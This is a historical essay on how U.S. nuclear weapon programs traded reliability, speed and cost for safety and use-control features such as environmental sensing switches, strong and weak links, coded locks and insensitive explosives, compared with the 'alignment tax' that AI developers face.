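# When organizations under competitive pressure accepted costly safety and control features: the record of weapons programs and what it suggests for AI

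## Why a nuclear weapon must always work and never go off by mistake

A nuclear weapon must detonate whenever the proper authority orders its use and must never detonate otherwise, even if a bomber burns on the runway, a technician crosses two wires or an officer decides to start a war alone. This is called the always/never requirement. During the Cold War, the United States and other nuclear powers had to decide, weapon by weapon, how much they would give up to make mistakes less likely. A switch, a lock or a less sensitive explosive could prevent a disaster, but it could also make the weapon slower, heavier, more expensive or a little more likely to fail. Governments and armed services accepted some of these features, refused others, and fitted a few that they then hardly used. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face similar choices, since safety can require them to give up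 capability, money or time while a rival gives up nothing. The weapons programs left a long record of how organizations behave in that position.

### What one added switch does

*One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) takes the name "always/never" from the political scientist Peter Feaver and explains why the two goals are difficult to engineer together. Any feature that prevents accidental or unauthorized use is also one more part that can break, and if it breaks at the wrong moment, the weapon is a dud.

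A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a switch sticks open once in a thousand times when it should close, and closes by accident once in a thousand times when it should stay open. Put two such switches in series, so that current must pass through both, and an accidental firing needs two accidental closures: one chance in a million. But now either switch can stick, and the chance of a dud rises to about one in 500. Wire the same two switches side by side and the figures change places. Duds become very rare and accidental firings twice as common. (All this assumes that the switches fail independently. A crash that crushes both at once ruins the calculation.)

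The designers of the first nuclear bombs wired them to always work, because the United States had enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that releases the energy, for only a few. The Los Alamos laboratory aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety. Some of the parts were household oven timers and tail-warning radars from bombers, so the designers duplicated them. They also gave each detonator two firing wires in parallel.

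By the early 1950s fissile material was more plentiful, and a joint civilian and military committee relaxed the goal to one dud in 100. That left far more room for safety devices. A switch that stuck once in a thousand times would have caused fifty times as many duds as the old goal allowed, but only a tenth as many as the new goal allowed. The Army still objected when engineers proposed an extra switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, arguing that it would hurt reliability. The Army was right that an extra switch would make duds more likely, but how much that mattered depended on the switch's failure rate and on the reliability goal, which the services helped set.

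### From separate cores to sealed weapons

For about a decade, "never" was easy to achieve in peacetime. The fissile material was kept in a capsule separate from the rest of the bomb, and crews inserted it in the aircraft's bomb bay only when preparing for a strike. Without the capsule, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion, no matter how hard it fell or how long it burned. Stevens calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic". Someone could still insert the capsule on purpose, but the military would first have had to get it from the civilian custodian, who kept it in a separate building on the site. Later capsule weapons were very safe but no longer absolutely so, because a motor-driven screw could insert the material in flight.

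In February 1950 the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped a nuclear weapon into the Pacific off British Columbia and bailed out. Four similar accidents followed that year. Weaver notes that none of these early accidents carried a risk of nuclear detonation, because the cores were kept separate from the weapons.

The ordinary explosive in a bomb could still kill people. As a young Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens watched a technician on a training exercise read a tester and realize that battery power had reached the circuits too early. The technician pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe, but doing so fired the detonators. The training model held a dummy charge. On a real warhead, hundreds of pounds of explosive would have gone off with the crew beside it.

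The capsule weapons were not ready for immediate use. Their batteries needed charging before a mission and lasted less than a month once installed. The services accepted this for a time because they expected enough warning of an attack to complete the preparations.

In the mid-1950s designers changed both the core and the battery. In the sealed-pit weapon, the factory permanently enclosed the fissile material inside a shell of high explosive. Designers favored this mainly because it used fissile material more efficiently. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) adds that sealed weapons needed much less maintenance and suited forces on alert. New thermal batteries could be stored indefinitely. They stayed inert until an electrical pulse activated them, then gave full power at once. Engineers spoke of "wooden bombs", which a crew could store with no more care than a plank.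 An emergency version of the first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for an air-defense missile, was produced in December 1956.

The drawback was that each weapon now held everything it needed for a nuclear explosion throughout its service life. Nobody could promise any longer that one would never go off by accident, so officials had to choose an acceptable probability, and their early numbers varied widely. Weaver describes one Defense Department study which assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as great earthquakes. It proposed a ceiling of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. A second study estimated a one-in-five chance that a hydrogen bomb would go off by accident in any decade if the weapons sat loaded on aircraft.

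For the earliest sealed weapons, the required limit on the chance of premature detonation ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set the limits that Donnell still listed as current in 2011: one premature detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes under normal conditions, and one in a million accidents. Walske also made one-point safety a firm rule. If the high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield must be below one in a million.

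A threshold like this also shapes incentives. Stevens records that the safety specialists worked by the principle of "no premium for safer". Once two competing designs had both reached the agreed level of safety, neither earned credit for exceeding it, and they competed on cost, size and weight. This kept designers from overselling small differences in safety, but it also meant that nearly all the pressure for safety had to come from the threshold and from whoever had the power to change it.

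### Who designed the weapons, who held them, who watched

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to develop, manufacture and keep American nuclear weapons. Congress rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board. The AEC's laboratories at Los Alamos and later Livermore designed the nuclear parts, and its Sandia laboratory designed the electrical system that arms and fires the weapon. The armed services stated what they needed, carried the weapons and would have used them in war. A Military Liaison Committee connected the services with the AEC, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the whole program.

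The military services wanted custody of the weapons. When the two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, first argued against this on technical grounds. He said the bombs were complex, and soldiers could not learn to recognize and develop the improvements the bombs needed. General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic organization, argued the next day that the weapons had to be ready in an emergency and under a single military command. In a memorandum he drafted after the meeting, Nichols added that splitting one function between two authorities left room for a failure to act. That July, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused and declared custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

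The government gradually dropped its refusal to give the military custody of nuclear weapons. In 1950, with war in Korea, Truman let the military store bombs without their nuclear capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. By 1959 the Defense Department had custody of all the weapons at the services' own storage sites. Sealed-pit weapons had meanwhile ended the compromise in which the military held the bombs and the AEC kept the capsules, because they had no separate capsule.

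Weapon design only narrowly stayed under civilian control. In 1952 negotiators considered limiting the AEC to the nuclear system and giving the military services the arming and fuzing parts. Stevens credits Donald Quarles, then Sandia's president, with defeating the idea, and agreements in January 1953 settled the matter. If Quarles had lost, the people who later proposed new arming switches would have worked for the services, which found those switches a nuisance.

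The civilians did not always put safety first. Sandia treated the delivery dates it owed the armed services as absolute. In 1954 one of its engineers, Del Olson, reported that problems with a safety switch threatened the schedule. Robert Poole, the vice president for development, made it clear that a delay was unacceptable, which Stevens takes to mean that some loss of safety was acceptable. Olson's group fixed the switch in time.

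### Accident, theft and misuse

Three kinds of protection are easy to confuse. Safety guards against accidents that detonate a weapon or scatter its plutonium, which can cause cancer when inhaled as fine particles. Security keeps outsiders from getting a weapon. Use control is meant to stop someone who already has one, such as a thief, an ally or one's own officer, from firing it without authority.

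The distinction matters because a device that solves one problem may do nothing for another. A coded lock does not make the wiring safe in a fire, and a less sensitive explosive will not stop a crew that knows how to arm its bomb. In January 1958 an Air Force study group reviewing a new missile warhead wrote that anyone with knowledge of the circuits, a little equipment and a little time could set it off at full yield. The group added that the same was true of every other warhead it had investigated. The main defense was guards and fences, which do little against people already inside.

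Use control became a serious worry in the late 1950s, when the United States began to place weapons with the forces of its NATO allies. Stevens doubts that anyone can put a meaningful probability on unauthorized use, because the risk depends on who is attempting it and how hard they try. The argument over use control differed from the one over accidents because engineers could test a switch in a furnace, but politicians had to judge whether an allied battery commander was loyal.

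### What a feature can cost

The most direct drawback of safety and control features is delay. The Navy long insisted on a removable part that the local commander held until the weapon was needed, but gave it up for submarine missiles because putting the part back took too long. The Army complained that such features could cause duds. They can also add weight, and a heavier warhead shortens a missile's range or takes up room that designers could have used to increase yield. New designs cost money, as do retrofits, which fit new devices to weapons already in service. Weaver writes that well into the 1980s it could take decades to win military approval and funding for changes that engineers thought urgent. Control features also limit a commander's freedom of action. If a weapon needs a code from somewhere else, the officer who holds the weapon cannot fire on his own judgment, and may be unable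 to fire at all if communications fail.

Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia vice president, used a chart in his briefings that set out 14 considerations in the deployment of nuclear weapons. Stevens reproduces it:

| | Emphasis in peacetime | Emphasis in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| **To improve** | Safety; security; control over unauthorized use | Deliverability; effectiveness; survivability; flexibility; battle management |
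| **To reduce** | Maintenance; logistical movements; training required | Reaction time; operational constraints; collateral damage |

The chart lists all three protections under peacetime and most of what they might damage under wartime. A service that accepts a slower reaction time in exchange for a lock is therefore giving up something it would need in a war that may never come, to prevent an event that has never happened, and it has little evidence about either. The chart omits purchase price. Stevens remarks that for conventional weapons one might try to get the most effect for the least money, but that nuclear weapons were a special case.

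Safety and quick reaction conflict less than the 1978 Pentagon history claims. It calls the need for quick reaction "not by any means compatible with the requirements for safety", but accidents can reduce readiness too. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the next day the United States permanently ended its airborne alert flights. The accident reduced the Air Force's readiness in a way that no safety device ever had.

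### The alignment tax

AI researchers call this sort of sacrifice the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system safe or aligned (reliably trying to do what its developers and users intend) rather than merely capable. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, but at the maximum tax the safe system is useless, so developers can only choose between deploying an unsafe system and deploying none.

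The earliest use of *alignment tax* recorded in Wiktionary's entry is from a talk that the researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for it in 2017 without using the name, on a page now kept on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*. Yudkowsky claimed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two more years, whichever was less. He supported this with analogies to space probes, hospital equipment and nuclear power plants, which show that safety usually takes extra work but not how much it takes in AI.

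Laboratories soon began to measure this tax. Askell and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), ran the same models with and without a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless, and found a small loss of performance with the prompt. Later papers define the tax differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model given almost no safety training has almost no tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) instead measures the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target, which is closer to how the weapons designers worked once they had their one-in-a-million requirement.

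The tax matters most where developers compete. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to skip it. Their example is a proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level, which would be safe but which nobody would follow. Christiano saw two solutions, which were to persuade or oblige developers to accept the tax, or to find methods that reduce it. Weapons programs tried both, in that a president could order a lock and an engineer could design one that opened faster.

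For any safety or control feature in a warhead or an AI model, it helps to ask who chose it, who gave something up for it, who benefited, and whether the sacrifice can be reversed. An organization that orders a safeguard shows less commitment to safety if others bear the burden. Sandia's engineers, for example, did not have to fly the bombers whose weapons might fail to detonate. People living under flight paths benefited from safer bombs but had no vote on their design. A heavier explosive stays in a warhead until somebody rebuilds it, whereas a commander who dislikes a coded lock may be able to defeat it just by making sure that everyone knows the code.

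## How the safety and control devices work, and what each one costs

Most of the devices that American designers used to meet the always/never requirement entered service between the late 1950s and the 1980s, and their drawbacks vary widely. A switch that closes only when it detects the motion of launch adds little weight and slightly raises the chance of a dud. A less sensitive explosive may require a redesigned warhead and nuclear tests to prove the design, and may add to the weight the missile has to carry.

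### The numbers designers worked to

The official standards limit both duds and unwanted detonations, but they allow duds far more often.

| Standard | What it limits | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability goal, 1940s | Failure to give full yield in wartime use | 1 in 50,000 uses |
| Reliability goal from the early 1950s | Failure to give full yield in wartime use | 1 in 100 uses |
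| One-point safety | A nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT when the explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1 million such detonations |
| Walske criteria (1968), normal conditions | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion weapon lifetimes |
| Walske criteria (1968), abnormal conditions | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million accidents or exposures |

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the letter in which Carl Walske set his criteria. The criteria set two limits, which apply only until the weapon receives a "prearm signal" that must arrive before the final arming steps can begin. In Walske's letter, that signal was the acceleration of launch. The criteria therefore cover storage, transport, alert duty and accidents, but not flight after a deliberate launch.

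Walske defined normal conditions as those in which the weapon must stay fully reliable, such as a storage bunker or a routine flight. Under abnormal conditions, such as a fuel fire or a lightning strike, the weapon must stay safe but need not work afterwards. Designers could therefore use parts that destroy themselves in a fire without reducing readiness.

The limits are strict. By a rough calculation, if 30,000 weapons, about the size of the American stockpile in the mid-1960s, just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would ever detonate prematurely would be about one in 33,000. Donnell counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons. If each had involved one weapon that just met the limit for abnormal conditions, the chance of a nuclear detonation in any of the 32 would have been about one in 31,000.

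The four-pound limit applies only to the nuclear part of an explosion. A weapon can meet the limit and still blow up with the force of hundreds of pounds of ordinary explosive, scattering plutonium.

### Switches that wait for flight

Early sealed-pit weapons relied mainly on a motor-driven ready/safe switch, which kept the batteries disconnected from the arming and firing parts until the crew sent it 28 volts from the aircraft. As Weaver explains, wiring damaged in a crash could supply the same voltage, and a crew member could bump the control by accident. In 1955 Don Cotter, who led a bomb project at Sandia, argued for an additional switch that would close only when it sensed that the weapon was on its way to a target. Engineers later called such switches environmental sensing devices. According to Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), the Genie air-defense missile had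 to speed up and then slow down before its warhead would arm, and many bombs would not arm below a set altitude.

Stevens was the project engineer when the W49, a warhead for the first American long-range missiles, received these switches in 1958. The Air Force study group that had found every warhead vulnerable to sabotage proposed relying on guards. Robert Peurifoy, then Stevens's supervisor, wanted protection inside the warhead. He had Stevens take a prototype motion-sensing switch from a bomb program and put two of them in the arming circuits. Sandia supplied the Air Force with modification kits by August 1959.

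Peurifoy wanted to guard against a mistake by friendly troops handling the warhead before they mounted it on the missile. Such mistakes were plausible. John Foster, a director of the Livermore laboratory, once saw a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently without authority.

The Army's engineers at Picatinny Arsenal objected. In the original plan, the switches closed when the warhead slowed down on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army's own arming equipment had to work at the same time, and the Army feared interference. Sandia's engineers had no time for a long argument, so they turned the switches around to respond to the acceleration of launch instead. This removed the possible interference at re-entry, but not the small added chance that a switch would stick. The Army never accepted that the devices were necessary, but they were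 installed because the Air Force study group endorsed them.

Sensing devices have two large gaps. Donnell points out that a bomb that falls from an aircraft by accident moves much like one dropped on purpose. Other weapons never fly, so they have no flight motion to detect. For a demolition charge that soldiers place by hand, Sandia used a locked cap over the connector that carries the arming signals. The Army put similar caps on two of its missiles.

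Engineers also changed the bomber. The standard control box let a crew member arm a bomb with two simple switch movements, so Sandia designed a box that was harder to operate by mistake and a separate cockpit switch that required a second person's agreement. The services had to buy this equipment, and at first they declined to pay for the new box. Strategic Air Command's bombers received the box in 1958 and the cockpit switch in 1959.

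### An illustration: two switches and one fire

If each switch has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to close when it should, and the same chance of closing when it shouldn't (both rates are invented), then two switches in series have about a one in 500 chance of producing a dud and a one in a million chance of both closing wrongly. Those figures hold only if the switches fail independently, and in a severe accident they may not.

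Suppose that each switch closes when it shouldn't in one in 1,000 severe accidents, and that some of these failures have a cause that affects both switches at once. A long fire could do this, since heat that melts the insulation in one switch will probably melt it in an identical switch a few inches away.

| Share of wrongful closings with a shared cause | Chance that both switches close in a severe accident | Chance of a dud |
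|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 500 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |

If one wrongful closing in ten has a shared cause, the pair is about a hundred times as likely to close wrongly as the simple multiplication suggests. If all of them do, the second switch doubles the number of duds and adds no safety. The dud column stays the same throughout because the calculation doesn't change how well the switches work in wartime.

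A single switch that failed less than once in a million times would avoid the problem, but nobody could show that it was that reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a switch fails less than once in 1,000 times, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. Wolfgang notes that these tests would use up far more switches than the weapons ever would. Designers therefore have to combine several weaker barriers and work hard to keep their failures independent. Elliott describes modern weapons that use two main safety switches of completely different construction, so that whatever ruins one is less likely to ruin the other.

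### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) in 1972, and weapons with it began to enter the stockpile in 1977. Earlier designers had often assumed that damage would make a weapon harmless, because a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuits, or a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. Donnell writes that these assumptions had no technical basis, and that some short circuits led to more dangerous faults.

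ENDS relies on three principles, the most important of which is isolation. Designers enclose the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. Because a completely sealed weapon could never be used, they also build in a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks the path through the barrier until someone deliberately arms the weapon.

The strong link depends on a second principle, incompatibility. The old ready/safe switch responded to plain 28-volt power, which a damaged aircraft could easily supply. A strong link responds only to the "unique signal", a fixed pattern, generally of 24 steps. Engineers chose the pattern because a fire, crash or faulty wire is unlikely to produce it. The pattern is not stored in the weapon and has to come from the aircraft or missile crew. An accidental fall can produce the acceleration that a sensing device responds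 to, but it is extremely unlikely to produce the right pattern.

No barrier survives every fire, however, so designers add inoperability, which means that a part the weapon needs to detonate fails permanently before the barrier does. This part, called the weak link, often contains a material that melts at a known temperature. Wolfgang compares the barrier to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar, which melts in a fire long before the lock softens. Engineers call this the "thermal race", and the weak link must fail first in every design.

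Wolfgang considers an imaginary warhead with an ordinary safety switch and two strong links, each of which fails at most once in 1,000 times. In normal storage, the chance that all three fail is at most one in a billion. If a crash brings a live power line down on the warhead, engineers assume that the ordinary switch is lost and count only the two strong links, which raises the limit to one in a million. If fuel then catches fire, they can no longer count on the strong links either, because fire can ruin both at once, as it did the pair of switches in the illustration. Only the weak link is left to provide protection. ENDS is designed so that the weak link fails before the strong links do, so the strong links do not have to outlast the fire.

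The system makes the weapon less reliable. A genuine arming signal has to pass through both strong links, and the weak link has to be intact, so a failure in any of these parts can cause a dud. In the illustration, the two strong links would account for a fifth of the one dud allowed in every 100 weapons. A strong link also locks permanently if it receives a wrong pattern. Designers want this in a crash, but if faulty equipment caused the error in wartime, the military would lose the use of a weapon.

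Donnell explains that the factory also has to control the materials and production of the critical parts more tightly, because engineers often cannot verify how a finished part will behave in an accident without destroying it. Sandia acknowledged in a 2008 fact sheet, *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, that limits on a warhead's mass and volume had forced compromises in applying the principles.

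ENDS did not, however, require nuclear tests, which made it cheaper than some of the alternatives. The evidence for this is good because it comes from both sides of the debate over a comprehensive test ban (CTB). In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the physicist von Hippel reports that Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon scientist who favored a ban, believed the laboratories could modernize the electrical systems without testing. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) defended continued testing on Livermore's behalf in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, but they also report that designers brought the B61 bomb up to modern safety and security standards without a nuclear test, except for its new explosive. The expense came from opening up thousands of existing weapons, so most of the stockpile did not get ENDS until a replacement or a scheduled overhaul.

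### Coded locks

The permissive action link (PAL) is a use-control device, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the correct code. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, suggested "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead" in October 1958, and the Kennedy administration later ordered coded locks for weapons in NATO countries. Crews needed anywhere from seconds to minutes to open the early models. Two people each held part of the code, so neither could open the lock alone.

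A PAL code has to be secret to prevent unauthorized use, whereas the unique signal of ENDS only has to be something that an accident will not produce. Stevens says that the American program carefully keeps the hardware and procedures for use control separate from those for safety. The benefits still overlap a little in practice because, as Elliott points out, strong links also make a weapon harder to use without permission.

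The delay is the easiest drawback to measure, but its importance depends on the weapon. A two-minute delay matters little before a flight of several hours, but it matters a great deal to an artillery battery about to be overrun. The lock also adds a part that can stick.

The larger difficulty is deciding who should hold the codes. Elliott observes that if one headquarters keeps them all, an enemy could disable the whole stockpile by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications. If officers farther down the chain of command hold them, units can act when cut off, but more people could leak or misuse the codes. Better engineering can shorten the unlocking time, but it cannot determine who should hold the codes. A government that wants tight control also has to pay for communications that will survive an attack.

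### One-point safety

An implosion weapon has to squeeze its core evenly from all sides to produce its full yield. If the explosive goes off at one point, the lopsided blast wrecks the weapon, and in some designs it can also start a brief chain reaction. The four-pound limit applies to the yield of that reaction.

The best way to meet the standard is to choose a core and explosive that are one-point safe by nature. Nothing then has to move or switch on, and no part can fail in use. But designers had to prove that a design was one-point safe, and during the Cold War this took nuclear tests. Miller and colleagues say that by 1958 more than a third of all tests of the new "boosted" fission devices, which served as triggers for hydrogen bombs, had been for one-point safety. Even so, new analysis showed that the tests had not covered the worst case for the B28 bomb. The government drastically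 slowed production and delivery, and Strategic Air Command suspended some missions in Europe, until designers moved production to a safer version that an earlier test had covered.

Miller and colleagues also list 15 weapon designs that needed nuclear tests after deployment, seven of which had problems or concerns with one-point safety. The list comes from officials who wanted testing to continue and so had a strong incentive to make it long. Still, it shows that laboratories repeatedly fielded weapons they wrongly believed met the standard. The problem lasted to the end of the Cold War. Von Hippel reports that new three-dimensional computer calculations had cast doubt on the one-point safety of some warheads, and Kidder pointed to nuclear artillery shells, whose small diameter makes the standard harder to meet.

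When a design is not inherently safe, engineers can use mechanical safing. Material placed inside the hollow core prevents a significant chain reaction, and a mechanism removes it shortly before use. This can allow a design to meet a safety standard it would otherwise fail, but the weapon will not work if the mechanism fails to remove the material.

### The W47, a safety device that made duds

The W47 was the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. The government assigned the warhead to Livermore in August 1957. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the missile was originally due to enter service in 1963, but pressure to move faster grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960.

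Shortly before the United States stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, a one-point test of the W47's trigger yielded the equivalent of about 100 tons of TNT, some 50,000 times the four-pound limit. Livermore could not test a better design during the moratorium, which lasted until 1961, so it added a mechanical safing device. Elliott describes this as a wire inside the core, made of cadmium and boron, which absorb neutrons. The arming mechanism had to pull the wire out completely to arm the warhead. Miller and colleagues say that other weapons had used such devices successfully and that the designers "had every confidence" in the W47.

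Inspectors later sampled warheads from the stockpile and found that in many of them the mechanism would not finish arming the weapon. Miller and colleagues state that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was rising as the warheads aged, but they give no percentage. Other published estimates range from half to three-quarters. A Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles, so by those estimates 8 to 12 of its warheads would have failed, when the general goal was one dud in 100.

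Accounts of the cause differ. Miller and colleagues blame chemical corrosion in the safing mechanism, while Elliott says that the wire became brittle and could break as it came out. Stevens summarizes a 1997 speech in which Foster described an early Livermore safing device that a physicist had designed in a hurry for a Navy weapon. The moving metal surfaces behaved differently in the sealed, oxygen-free warhead than they had in open-air tests, and the resistance became too great for the spring-driven motor. Sandia had been unable to get enough electrical power from the Navy for a stronger electric motor. Stevens does not name the warhead, but the description fits the W47. Miller and colleagues worked at the laboratory that had designed the W47, so their explanation probably deserves the most weight. The other accounts may describe parts of the same problem.

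No adjustment to the mechanism solved the problem. The laboratory had to replace the whole fission trigger with one it knew to be one-point safe without moving parts. It then needed a nuclear test to certify the new combination, the kind of test that the moratorium had ruled out when Livermore chose the device.

In the W47, the shared-cause problem affected reliability. Every warhead had the same mechanism and aged in the same way, so the failures came together. If each warhead had failed independently once in 100 times, a submarine would almost never have carried more than one or two duds. The fault was also easy to miss, because a warhead with the wire stuck in its core is safe to store and handle. Only the inspections revealed it. By accepting the safety device, the Navy had unknowingly gone to sea with a much weaker deterrent, and Stevens writes that it "did not soon forgive the errors".

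### Explosives that are hard to set off

None of the electrical devices can stop a crash from detonating the ordinary explosive around the plutonium. Von Hippel reports that such an explosion could spread inhalable plutonium particles over hundreds of square kilometers. If a warhead burns without exploding, the contaminated area is about one square kilometer, and most of the particles are too large to inhale.

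Officials first dealt with this danger by limiting its size. In 1958 a joint board of the AEC and the Defense Department assumed that an accident would happen and capped the amount of plutonium that could be kept together in open storage. It set the cap so that if every weapon there exploded, the expected lung dose for a person at the fence 600 meters away would be 15 rem. The rule was simple and required no change to any weapon, but it required more storage space and did not protect towns under bombers' flight paths.

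Insensitive high explosive (IHE) makes an accidental explosion less likely because it can withstand impacts and fires that would set off older explosives. It is bulkier and heavier for the same effect, so a designer must make the warhead larger or accept a lower yield. This may be a minor inconvenience for a bomb carried under a large aircraft, but it can be a serious problem for a missile. The Navy chose the older explosive for the W88, a warhead for its Trident II missile, because of size and weight.

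Changing the explosive also changes how the core implodes, so designers cannot simply swap one explosive for another. They learned this from the W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. In 1959, when it was almost ready for production, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people and showed that its explosive was too sensitive. The laboratory switched to a safer, slightly less energetic explosive, which was not yet IHE but raised the same design difficulty. Because of the testing moratorium, the scientists relied on calculations and experiments without a nuclear yield. They were so confident in the results that they did not test the warhead as soon as the moratorium ended, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they did test it, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield, too little for the Army's purposes. A corrected design passed its test within three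 months.

Insensitive high explosive (IHE) may also perform poorly in the cold. The W80, a cruise-missile warhead, was ready for deployment in 1981 when a test at low temperature gave only a small part of the expected yield. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* blames IHE, which it says burned poorly in the cold. Miller and colleagues confirm the failure but do not name the cause, and Elliott's list of the stockpile shows the W80 as having no IHE. Miller and colleagues also report that the B61 showed a similar but milder sensitivity to cold in the early 1980s, after designers had developed a version with IHE. This fits the magazine's explanation but does not prove it. In both cases the designers had to modify the weapon.

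These costs help explain why adoption was slow. Von Hippel notes that only a quarter of the American stockpile had insensitive explosive at the start of 1990.

### Pits that survive a fire

Even if the explosive does not detonate, burning jet fuel can melt the plutonium and let it escape with the smoke and ash. A fire-resistant pit encases the plutonium in a shell meant to hold the molten metal through a fuel fire lasting several hours. The shell makes most sense together with insensitive explosive, because a detonation would still scatter the plutonium.

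The shell is part of the core, so engineers cannot add it during routine maintenance as they could a new switch. It requires a new or substantially rebuilt warhead, which in 1990 still had to be designed and tested. The shell also protects a smaller area than insensitive explosive does, the square kilometer around a fire rather than the hundreds of square kilometers downwind of an explosion. A panel that the physicist Sidney Drell led for the House Armed Services Committee nevertheless recommended fire-resistant pits for every warhead loaded on aircraft. Kidder took no position on this. In 2005 Elliott listed only two weapons in the stockpile that had both such a pit and insensitive explosive, the B83 bomb and the W87 missile warhead.

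The Drell panel also wanted the laboratories to study a more radical design, which would keep the plutonium in a hardened container, away from the explosive, until just before the warhead reached its target. This would restore much of the protection of the old removable capsules without requiring a crew to assemble anything. Kidder warned that developing the design would take a very large number of nuclear tests and that it would reduce the weapon's performance, and he doubted that the extra safety justified these drawbacks.

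## Civilians impose locks on NATO's nuclear weapons, 1960–1964

Congress and the White House put coded locks, called permissive action links, on American nuclear weapons in Europe. The armed services had not asked for the locks and their senior commanders opposed them, but President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962.

### What the Joint Committee saw in Europe

In November and December 1960, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. American law required the United States to keep possession of its weapons in peacetime, but the members found some already mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, saw nuclear bombs hanging under West German aircraft with one young American soldier guarding them, according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot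 a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*.

Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired the touring group, described its worries at a closed meeting two years later. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), he said the United States held "technical custody" of the weapons but "very little real custody". He feared spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and something like a "Colonel's Revolt". France worried him most. Gunmen had just put seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield expected political chaos if de Gaulle died.

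The arrangement might also have been illegal. Ramey, who directed the committee's staff, explained the problem in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited the transfer of finished weapons to other countries. In 1958 the Defense Department had told Congress it would keep the nuclear parts separate from allied aircraft and missiles. It then adopted a "two-key" system, in which an American warhead sat on an allied missile and an officer from each country held one of the keys needed to launch it. Ramey thought this left the United States with joint possession at most. The committee was not officially told about the system until it asked, and its members had already assured the rest of Congress that the law allowed no such transfers.

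The staff considered several solutions. One was to store the warheads apart from the aircraft and missiles again, which would have made the forces on alert much slower to launch. Ramey suggested that a force drawn from all the NATO countries share custody with American guards, so that no host country could easily seize the American key.

### Agnew's switch

Agnew's idea was less disruptive. He knew that Sandia had already built a coded switch for another purpose, and realized that a similar switch inside each weapon would let an ally hold a bomb without being able to arm it. Unlike Iklé in 1958, Agnew could point to existing hardware, and he was advising politicians who had just seen why they might want it.

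An AEC commissioner had traveled with the group. After the tour, the members discussed the idea with the AEC, and its laboratories started work at once. Agnew later demonstrated an early version at a closed hearing. Stevens quotes part of an AEC policy on research into weapon command and control, dated February 26, 1961, about five weeks after Kennedy took office.

The device was first called a Prescribed Action Link. Its sponsors changed "Prescribed" to "Permissive", hoping it would sound less restrictive to officers. The new name appeared in White House papers by the autumn of 1961, although Holifield was still saying "Prescribed" a year later.

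### The halt and the officers' objections

After reading the committee's report, Kennedy stopped sending additional nuclear weapons to allied forces. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, kept the halt in place until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. About 500 warheads were already in Europe for allied use. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, wanted more, and several allies had bought American aircraft and missiles on the understanding that warheads would follow.

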